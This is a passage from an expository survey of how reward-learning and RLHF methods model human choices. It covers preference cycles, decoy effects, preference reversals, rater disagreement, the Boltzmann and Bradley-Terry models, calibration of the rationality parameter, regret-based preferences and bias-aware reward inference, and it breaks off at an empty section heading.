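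In 1969 Tversky designed five gambles to produce preference cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) lists them as follows, with expected values added here.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
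| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, where 7/24 and 8/24 look much alike. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles might therefore choose by the prize, taking A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The difference in chances between A and E is obvious, so the same person might choose E over A. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight students who seemed most prone to this, and showed them every pair 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and reported that some students' preferences were circular.

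In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that majorities can form a circle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. They imagine a student whose adviser lets him choose two possible meeting places and then picks one. She takes the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. It turns out that she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Each day she has a perfectly transitive ranking, but the ranking changes with the day. (Majority votes among several people can form a circle for the same reason.)

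Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different condition. If a person's ranking is transitive at every moment, however often it changes, her choice probabilities must satisfy

$$P(A\text{ over }B)+P(B\text{ over }C)-P(A\text{ over }C)\le 1$$

If a person ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, she also ranks A above C, so she should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, changing rankings can't explain her choices, even though her majority choices fit the single ranking A, B, C. The adviser's choices pass the test because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most the test allows.

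Six of Tversky's eight students had choice frequencies outside these limits, but only one student's deviation was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated prizes and two more sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices fell significantly outside the limits, both from the same student. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate could produce that many by chance.

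This preserves transitivity, but the Boltzmann model with fixed rewards still fails. It predicts that the option with the higher reward is chosen more than half the time. Fitted to the adviser's choices, it would give all three places the same reward and predict even odds for each pair, yet anyone who knows what day it is can predict her choice. As with the diner's dessert, a designer could repair the model by recording the missing circumstance, in this case the day.

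### Separating cycles from errors

Birnbaum (2021) argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that the inequality is a poor test, because it can both miss real cycles and indicate false ones. A person whose preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and a transitive ranking the rest of the time would pass, because the cycles cancel out in her choice frequencies. Another person, who always ranks X above Y above Z, would fail despite having no cycle if he pressed the wrong button 10% of the time when comparing X with Y and Y with Z, and 30% of the time when comparing X with Z.

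His remedy is to ask the same question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. He assumes that a person's real preference does not change during the session, so a changed answer must be an error. If someone errs with probability *e* each time, her two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Someone who changes 18% of her answers therefore has an error rate of 10%. From the error rates, one can calculate how often errors alone would produce the same cycle twice in one session, and compare that with how often it happens.

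Birnbaum applied the method to gambles that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had built to produce cycles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna reported that for some sets of gambles a cycle was the most common pattern. Birnbaum (2020) reexamined their 11 sets in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* and found significant evidence of cycles in four.

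In his own experiment, he gave those four sets to 22 students over 30 sessions, so each student faced every choice 60 times. Seven students had significant cycles at least part of the time, but the most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22. One student followed the likelier-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time. Another made mostly transitive choices at first, then followed the same cycle without exception in each of the last eight sessions. That student's overall choice frequencies would have passed both Tversky's majority test and the inequality.

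The result depends heavily on the experiment. Birnbaum estimated that cycles made up 14% of the 22 students' preference patterns. Among 220 students who answered questions about the same gambles in only two blocks, the estimate was about 3%, which was still more than errors could explain.

Response times offer another way to detect errors. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so slow choices are more likely to be mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, count a person as preferring X to Y only if, for any time limit, she chose X at least as often as Y among the answers she gave within it. They applied this rule to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 participants. The rule settled every preference in only about a fifth of the possible cycles in the larger experiment, and in about half in the smaller. Among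 these, the preferences were cyclic 19% of the time in one experiment and 14% in the other.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can account for these cases. That claim holds only if speed tracks strength of preference from moment to moment. If the adviser took the same time to answer every day of the week, her preferences would count as cyclic under the rule because her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking would still be transitive each day.

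The evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is stronger than it was in 2011, but it applies to a minority of people, some of the time, and mostly to gambles that researchers designed to elicit cycles. Outside gambling, the conference abstract *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the moral choices of all 28 participants fitted a single transitive preference plus noise. The evidence that preferences change is better than the evidence for cycles. In Birnbaum's experiment, 14 of the 22 students showed signs of changing their real preferences between sessions, and a reward model that assumes fixed preferences misrepresents those students whether or not their preferences are cyclic.

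### Decoys

Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Itamar Simonson and Tversky tested this in 1992 by offering people a choice between six dollars and an elegant Cross pen. In that group, 36% took the pen. Another group had the same choice plus a second, less attractive pen. Only 2% chose the second pen, but the share who took the Cross pen rose to 46%. The inferior pen acted as a decoy by making the Cross pen look good in comparison.

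If the Boltzmann model were right, the decoy would have drawn its 2% from the money and the Cross pen in proportion to their earlier shares, leaving the Cross pen with 35%. To fit the observed shares at β = 1, the reward gap between the money and the Cross pen would have to shrink from 0.58 to 0.12, even though neither had changed.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to chatbot answers. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that decoys worked when people read numerical descriptions of products, but largely stopped working when people saw pictures or tasted the products. Raters who read whole answers may be more like the people who saw or tasted the products. Still, the question matters for RLHF because some developers have raters rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to a prompt,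 then split each ranking into separate pairs for training.

### Choosing, pricing and judging one thing at a time

The way an experimenter asks about two options can reverse which one people appear to prefer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets, one likely to win a small prize and the other a long shot at a large one. In a 1990 review, Tversky and Richard Thaler give the example of an 8/9 chance of $4 and a 1/9 chance of $40. When people chose between the two, 71% took the likely win, but when they put a price on each, 67% priced the long shot higher. A common explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so asking for one draws attention to the size of the prize.

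Someone may say that the long shot is worth $6 to her and the likely win $3.50, and then choose the likely win. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum, and found that most such reversals occurred because people priced the long shot above the sum they would actually take in place of it. People's choices were mostly consistent with each other, and cyclic preferences explained only about a tenth of the reversals.

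A similar reversal can happen when the question stays the same but people see the options one at a time. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked what people would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 on average for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000.

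So an algorithm that learned from prices would infer a different reward function from one that learned from choices, and more data of either kind would not remove the difference.

### Comparisons of chatbot answers

Chatbot developers also have to choose whether to ask raters to score each answer separately or to say which of two is better. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected both kinds of judgement in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), and found that the preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time. Some of this probably reflects ties, since a rater may give two answers the same score but still prefer one if pressed. But the raters also seemed to weigh different qualities. They gave higher scores to answers packed with information, and paid more attention to accuracy when they compared two answers directly. A model trained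 on comparisons beat one trained on scores when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored them.

Raters also often disagree with each other. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

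We can't tell from these figures alone whether the raters are careless or want different things. Suppose two raters have identical tastes and each picks the better answer with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.84, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a typical difference of 1.65 between the two answers' scores. But two raters who never make an error and have different tastes on 27% of the pairs would also agree 73% of the time, and no single set of scores would describe them both.

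Birnbaum's method of asking each question twice could help here, because a rater who gives the same answer both times is probably not guessing. Reports on RLHF data seldom include such a check. Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler included one in a 2018 study that trained a translation system on human ratings. Their raters agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with other people's, but were still far from consistent, so noise explained only part of the disagreement between raters.

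Collecting more comparisons averages out this kind of noise, but not a preference that most raters share for the wrong reason. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. Overall preference scores also underweighted factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive, as expected if assertive answers earn a higher reward.

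Length can sway raters in a similar way. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on an answer's length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought in their experiments. A longer answer can be better if the user wanted the extra detail. But the comparisons don't record why a rater chose it, so unless developers train raters to discount length or adjust for it afterwards, the reward model will give credit for length whether or not the user wanted the detail.

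## The view that a noisy reward model is good enough

Designers can keep the reward model even if they accept all the evidence that people depart from it. The model gives each person one reward function and treats whatever the function fails to explain as error. Designers can use it without believing that people really are maximisers who make random errors, as long as they think the inferred reward will be accurate enough for the machine's task and a more elaborate model would introduce mistakes of its own.

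### Deriving the Boltzmann model

One argument for the view is that the Boltzmann model assumes very little. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person whose choices are satisfactory on average, in the sense that her average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average. Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the options, because any other pattern would build in information that the observer lacks. The problem is to maximise

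$$-\sum_a P(a)\ln P(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a P(a)R(a)=R_{\max}-\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_a P(a)=1$$

The standard method adds each constraint to the entropy with a multiplier, here β for the average and λ for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each *P*(*a*) to zero:

$$-\ln P(a)-1+\beta R(a)+\lambda=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(a)=e^{\lambda-1}\,e^{\beta R(a)}$$

The factor containing λ is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the result is the Boltzmann model. The rationality parameter β is set to the value that gives the right average. As ε shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. β is zero if the person does only as well as chance, and negative if she does worse.

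Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a person's choices earn an average reward of 1.5. The derivation gives a β of 0.83 and probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% for choosing each option. Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing" inspired the derivation, but he had in mind people who accept any option above a threshold. Someone who accepts any option worth at least 1, and picks evenly among those, also averages 1.5 but never takes the worst option.

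The derivation therefore justifies the Boltzmann model for an observer who knows a person's average performance and nothing else. An observer who also knows that a diner gives in to temptation near a donut shop should add that as a constraint, and the resulting model would no longer depend on reward alone.

### Reading all feedback as choice

The model's other attraction is its range. Jeon and colleagues show that it can interpret many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about one reward function. The designer has to specify the set *C* of things the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each of them into something the robot might do. The probability that she does *c* is then

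$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

| Feedback | What the person could have done | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two behaviours | The behaviour she picks |
| Demonstration | Take any possible path | The path she takes |
| Correction | Push the robot's arm in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
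| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the plan |
| Instruction | Give any relevant instruction | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |

Suppose a robot plans to cross a rug and assigns equal probability to crossing being worth 1 more or 1 less than standing still. Its owner switches it off. At β = 1, she would do this 73% of the time if crossing were worse and 27% of the time if it were better, so the robot raises its probability that crossing is worse to 73%. If she also picks standing still when asked to compare the two, the probability rises to 88%.

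Considering the options a person passed over also helps in interpreting language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the person's instruction with others they might have given.

The method relies on assumptions that are easy to get wrong. Nobody observes the full set of options behind a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing this set wrongly can make the inferred reward worse. Multiplying the evidence from several kinds of feedback is also valid only if their errors are independent. If the owner misjudged where the robot was heading, that mistake may have caused both of her responses, in which case 88% is too high.

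### When a correct ranking is enough

Another argument for this view is that systems trained this way work in practice. In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Part of this improvement came from training InstructGPT to imitate good answers. Raters also judged the finished model by the same kind of comparison used to train it, so a bias they shared would have favored it in the test. Still, a reward model that completely misrepresented people's preferences could hardly have produced this result.

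One explanation is that RLHF doesn't need an exact reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the scores only have to put answers in the right order. For example, if ten answers are scored from 1 to 10, squaring the scores doesn't change which answer is best. Bradley–Terry models and ordinary classifiers that predict which answers win are both trained to order answers correctly, so Sun and colleagues conclude that developers could use either.

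Only the order of the scores matters if the chatbot can pick any answer and be sure of its quality. When it is unsure, the distances between scores matter too, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern needed gambles to measure utility. Suppose a chatbot has a 40% chance of guessing a fact correctly, but could instead admit that it doesn't know. If a right answer scores 2, an admission 1 and a wrong answer 0, guessing averages 0.8 and training favours the admission. If a right answer scores 10 instead, the order is the same, but guessing averages 4 and training favours the guess.

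Raters also disagree, which makes it less clear which order is correct. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if every rater judges every pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 149 comparisons and A only 102. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the model ranks a majority favourite such as A first when the data contain only one judgment of each pair. They argue that this explains much of RLHF's success, since developers usually have only one person label each pair. When several people label a pair, the developer can use the majority's choice as the single label.

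A single rater drawn from this group has a 49% chance of preferring B to A, in which case the reward model would learn that B is better. The theorem guarantees only that the reward model learns the favourite in the recorded labels, which may not be the favourite of the people the raters represent.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Designers who keep the Boltzmann model can still choose β carefully, though many leave it at 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that β should vary with the kind of feedback, because steering a robot well is usually harder than saying which of two routes is better. They calibrate β by giving a person a known reward function to act on and finding the value that makes her responses most probable.

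The simulations used small grid maps where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The algorithm saw five responses for each of four known reward functions, then had to infer an unknown one from five more. When the simulated person made many errors, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a robot thinks A is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than B. A is actually better, but the person chooses B by mistake. If the robot assumes that β is 1, the probability it assigns to A being better falls from 50% to 27%. If it assumes 3, the probability falls to 5%, and if it assumes 10, to less than 0.01%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the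 person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, so assuming too low a value only makes the robot less confident.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. Their results suggest an exception for robots that choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and a robot that assumed 1 for both chose its questions poorly because it underrated the comparisons. Jeon and colleagues had found demonstrations more useful early on and comparisons more useful later. Ghosal and colleagues found that which type is more useful depends on the person. When a person makes many errors, comparisons are more informative, because a careless demonstration may follow one of many paths that reveal nothing about what the person wants.

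The view is hardest to defend when people's errors are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected the future, people who attended mostly to the most intense moments of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two groups and made no difference for the third. In many cases, an algorithm that knew the exact bias did far better than one that only fitted β.

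When the simulated behaviour was extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model described it well, and the same β worked for different reward functions. But the algorithm could not recover the true reward, because many reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well. A designer who checked only how well the model predicted behaviour would not have noticed the problem.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons almost perfectly. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations and did not worsen inference from the comparisons. The sample is very small, and the method requires giving people a reward function to act on, which may not reveal how carefully they pursue their own goals. Using a single β for each kind of feedback also treats every response of that kind as equally reliable, whereas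 a designer could lower β only for responses that seem biased.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The main objection to the Boltzmann model applies even to people who choose sensibly. The economist Daniel McFadden set it out in the 1970s with an example about commuting. Suppose someone drives to work half the time and takes a blue bus the other half, so the model gives the car and the bus the same reward *r*. The bus company then adds a red bus with the same route, timetable and fare. If she doesn't care about colour, she will still drive half the time and divide her other trips between the buses. The model, however, now has three options with equal rewards:

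$$P(\text{car})=\frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r}+e^{\beta r}+e^{\beta r}}=\frac13$$

The model predicts that the commuter will drive a third of the time, because it keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus fixed. It failed in the same way with the decoy pen. A designer could blame that failure on inconsistent buyers, but the commuter's choices are not inconsistent.

The same flaw distorts reward inference. Suppose a person can reach a door through an open hall, where the robot's map contains 100 nearly identical routes, or through a corridor, where it contains one. If she uses the corridor half the time, fitting the model with β = 1 gives the corridor a reward about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) higher than each route through the hall. A more detailed map with more routes through the hall would raise this estimate, even though her behaviour would be the same.

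Near-duplicates also cause trouble when raters see only two answers at a time, as chatbot raters usually do. Suppose raters are evenly split between an answer and a very different rival. The developer corrects a typo in the answer, and 99% of raters prefer the corrected version to the original. The Bradley–Terry model must then score the corrected version 4.6 points higher than the original, so it predicts that 99% of raters will also prefer it to the rival. But correcting a typo would hardly sway so many raters who were torn between two very different answers.

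Sun and colleagues describe each rater as adding a personal bias to an answer's true score. They assume that the difference between the biases for two answers follows the same distribution for every pair. That assumption fails here because the biases would mostly cancel out for two versions of one answer.

Designers can repair the model and still use a single reward function. Economists often use a nested model, in which the commuter first chooses between driving and taking a bus, and then chooses which bus to take. To build one, the designer has to know which options the person regards as similar. The typo example also doesn't refute the argument from ranking, because the corrected answer should rank above the original. The model gets the size of the gap between their rewards wrong, which matters when the chatbot has to weigh risks.

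### Partial return and regret

Some apparent errors come from a wrong assumption about what people are comparing. In robotics and games, raters often watch two short clips from a longer task and say which they prefer. Most algorithms assume that raters compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that they compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

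$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big[\text{partial return}+V(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V* is the value of a state if the agent acts perfectly from there on, as in Bellman's equation.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is four moves away. In one clip, the van makes three moves towards the destination. In the other, it makes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin.

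| | Towards the destination | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best possible score from the end of the clip | 49 | 43 |
| Regret (best score from the start is 46) | 0 | 5 |

At β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 27% of raters will prefer the van that drives towards its destination, while the regret model predicts 99%. A designer who assumed partial return would treat most of these raters as mistaken, when they had also considered what would happen after the clip ended.

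Knox and colleagues found that regret described real people's preferences better than partial return did and led to better learned rewards. But the regret model assumes that raters can judge how well the van could do from each position, which is hard in a complicated task. The choice between the two models matters less when raters judge complete answers from a chatbot. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the models make the same predictions if both behaviours start from the same point, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. The difference could become important if developers train chatbots on comparisons of unfinished conversations.

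### Fitting people to the model

Designers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with a delivery game like the one above. They taught all participants the game's scoring, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips.

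- In the display experiment, the screen showed either the partial return or the regret of each clip. The three groups, including one that saw neither, had 39 to 43 people each.
- In the training experiment, groups of 10 learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it.
- In the question experiment, groups of nine saw different wording. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage partial return, or reflected "better decision-making", to encourage regret.

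The table shows how often participants chose the clip the target model ranked higher, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence. In the last row, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from an unfamiliar space game.

| Experiment | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
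| Question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

In every control group, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, which supports Knox and colleagues' earlier finding. Because people's choices already fit regret better, there was less room to push them further towards it, and neither the new wording nor the training for a new game did so. Displaying the quantities could push people towards either regret or partial return, but a real developer couldn't display them without already having the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn.

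Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effect is hard to control. In a further experiment, the van could enter tunnels that took it to random places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up. The wording instead significantly increased agreement with the regret model, which scores the decision without counting luck. The samples were also small and selective. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment, mostly for failing checks of comprehension or attention.

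### Whether conforming answers are truer

Since the researchers had chosen the game's scoring, they could check whether answers that fitted the model better also led to a better reward function. They often did. In the display experiment, for example, the learned rewards produced near-optimal driving more often when participants had seen the matching quantity. But although the participants trained to use partial return followed the rule much more closely than the control group, the rewards learned from their answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering the reward from partial returns.

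Asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), these participants averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 among those trained to use regret. Many had evidently marked clips as better when they didn't think so. Someone who prefers to see the van heading for its destination, but has learned to reward the coin, gives an answer that fits the partial-return model but misstates her preference.

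Influencing raters is not always a distortion, though, because no way of asking is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. The question "Which path do you prefer?" may also be ambiguous. Buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. If one rater judges the outcome and another judges the decision, they can disagree even if they value everything alike. A more precise question would remove that disagreement without changing what either of them wants.

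Outside a game, a developer has no official score to check the result against. The developer can still ask raters whether they agree with the rule and approve of how the trained system behaves. But checking how well the model fits the answers is no longer a useful test, because people who have learned to answer as the model predicts will appear to confirm it even if it misrepresents what they want.

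## The view that biases should be modelled and corrected

Designers can also accept people's answers as they are and model the mistakes in them. On this view, behaviour still reveals what people value, as long as the model describes how they err. Suppose a roulette player bets on red because black has come up five times in a row. She is committing the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one colour makes the other more likely. An observer who knows about the fallacy can conclude that she wants to win, whereas one who assumes that she understands the odds can only conclude that she likes red.

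Correcting for biases means replacing the Boltzmann model in the Bayesian formula for reward inference with a model of a biased person. The machine then pursues the inferred reward without copying the bias. An assistant that modelled the player correctly would tell her that red is no more likely than before.

### Changing one part of the planning equation

Psychologists have described far more biases than anyone could model one by one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, obtain a range of them from Bellman's equation, written here with a reward that can also depend on the next state *s*′:

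$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Changing one part of the equation at a time produces a different kind of person.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann probabilities replace the maximum | Random errors |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it | Neglect of later rewards |
| Probabilities *P* | Raise them for good outcomes | Optimism |
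| Probabilities *P* | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between them | Misjudging one's control over events |
| Reward *r* | Make losses count more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Give extra weight to the largest single reward | Caring about the best moment and not the total |

A lower discount factor leads a person, like the delivery robot described earlier, to leave the parcel at the depot even if she would be better off driving on to the customer.

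An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by *e* to the power of ω times its value, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a gamble pays 2 or nothing with equal probability. If ω is 1, she behaves as if the chance of winning were 88%, so she values the gamble at 1.76 and chooses it over a guaranteed 1.5.

In the model of loss aversion, the person values a gain of *r* at log(1 + *r*) and a loss of the same size at −*c* log(1 + *r*). If *c* is 2, she refuses an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, because its value to her is about −2.1, but she accepts it if *c* is 1. This version leaves out prospect theory's probability weights.

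### How a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated people. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody has independent access to their true reward functions, so an experimenter would have to assume which biases affected their choices before she could check the rewards the algorithm inferred.

Each simulated person moved between ten states, choosing between two actions in each, and where an action led was partly random. Three of the states gave a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm's input was up to 30 steps of the person's behaviour and an exact description of their bias, including its strength.

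For every bias except loss aversion, the algorithm inferred the reward better at one or more strengths of the bias than it did from a perfectly rational person. The researchers had expected the rational person's reward to be the easiest to infer. At its best setting, optimism helped more than any other bias. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so this is evidence that a bias can help, but not that people's actual biases usually do.

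A bias can help an observer infer a person's reward function, because a rational person may behave the same way under several different ones. Suppose someone can take an item or leave it, and the item is worth 1, 2 or 3 to her. If she is rational, she always takes it, so the observer can't tell which value is right. If she is a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 1, she takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on the value, and an observer who watches for long enough can tell these rates apart. The exact value matters if a robot later has to weigh the item against something new. Chan and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much more an observer can learn from a Boltzmann chooser than from a rational person.

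The proof assumes that the observer already knows β, which choices alone cannot separate from the size of the rewards.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into the right-hand lane, which held two slower cars, while keeping up her speed. Chan and colleagues tried four different weights for speed in her reward function and had her plan three, five or seven steps ahead. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the two cars whatever the weight. When she planned three or five steps ahead, she merged between them if the weight was low, but left the road to overtake the car in front if it was high.

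After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the algorithm typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than guessing among four possible weights. The figure was 44% for the driver who planned five steps ahead and 50% for the one who planned three.

The short-sighted driver's goals are easier to infer because she leaves the road, but nobody would want her to do that in traffic. Chan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training for raters, this would change people to suit the algorithm. It would work only if people could imitate the bias closely enough to match the algorithm's model, which the simulations could not test.

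### How a wrong model can be worse than none

The benefit disappears if the algorithm assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues' algorithm treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers with a β of 10, it could give the true reward function a lower probability than it did before seeing any behaviour.

For example, suppose a short-sighted person can collect one reward nearby or another farther away, and never plans far enough ahead to consider the farther one. A robot starts with a 50% probability that the farther reward is worth 3 more than the nearer one and 50% that it is worth 3 less. The person goes to the nearer reward twice. She would have done this whichever reward was worth more, so the probabilities should stay at 50%. But a robot that assumes the Boltzmann model with a β of 1 lowers the probability that the farther reward is better to 0.2%. If the farther reward is in fact better,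 the robot would have done better to ignore her choices.

In the simulations, the damage from assuming the Boltzmann model was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of that damage. In many cases, algorithms that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, or mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, did better than those that assumed the Boltzmann model.

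However, learning more from a biased person than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias. A theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot identify a person's biases, so the model has to come from another source. One option is to study people in a task where the reward is already clear.

### Habits in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to model habits using Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Suppose someone can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. She takes A four days in a row. If the reward depends only on the length of the walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts that she will most likely take B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

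Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single choices. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. The probability that a person has policy π is

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where *J*(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but whichever policy a person has, she keeps. Suppose the model starts with a 73% probability that she takes B nine days out of ten and A on the tenth, and a 27% probability of the reverse. Four days of A raise the probability that A is her usual route to more than 99.9%, so the model gives her a 90% chance of taking A on the fifth day.

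The researchers then tried to predict each move in recordings of people playing Overcooked together in three kitchen layouts. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Some players took the same inefficient action each time they reached a certain spot. The policy model learned to predict this action, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting the efficient one.

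An AI partner trained with the policy model also cooperated better with a simulated human player than a partner trained with the Boltzmann model did. But this advantage probably didn't come from learning the player's habits during the game, because a version with no memory of the player's earlier moves did about as well.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain people's behaviour even when given the right reward function, it has no chance of recovering that function from their behaviour. They left reward inference to later work. Habits are harder to interpret in that task, because someone who takes route A every day may do so out of habit or because she likes the park along the way. The policy model can predict her next walk without identifying the reason.

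### Imperfect memory

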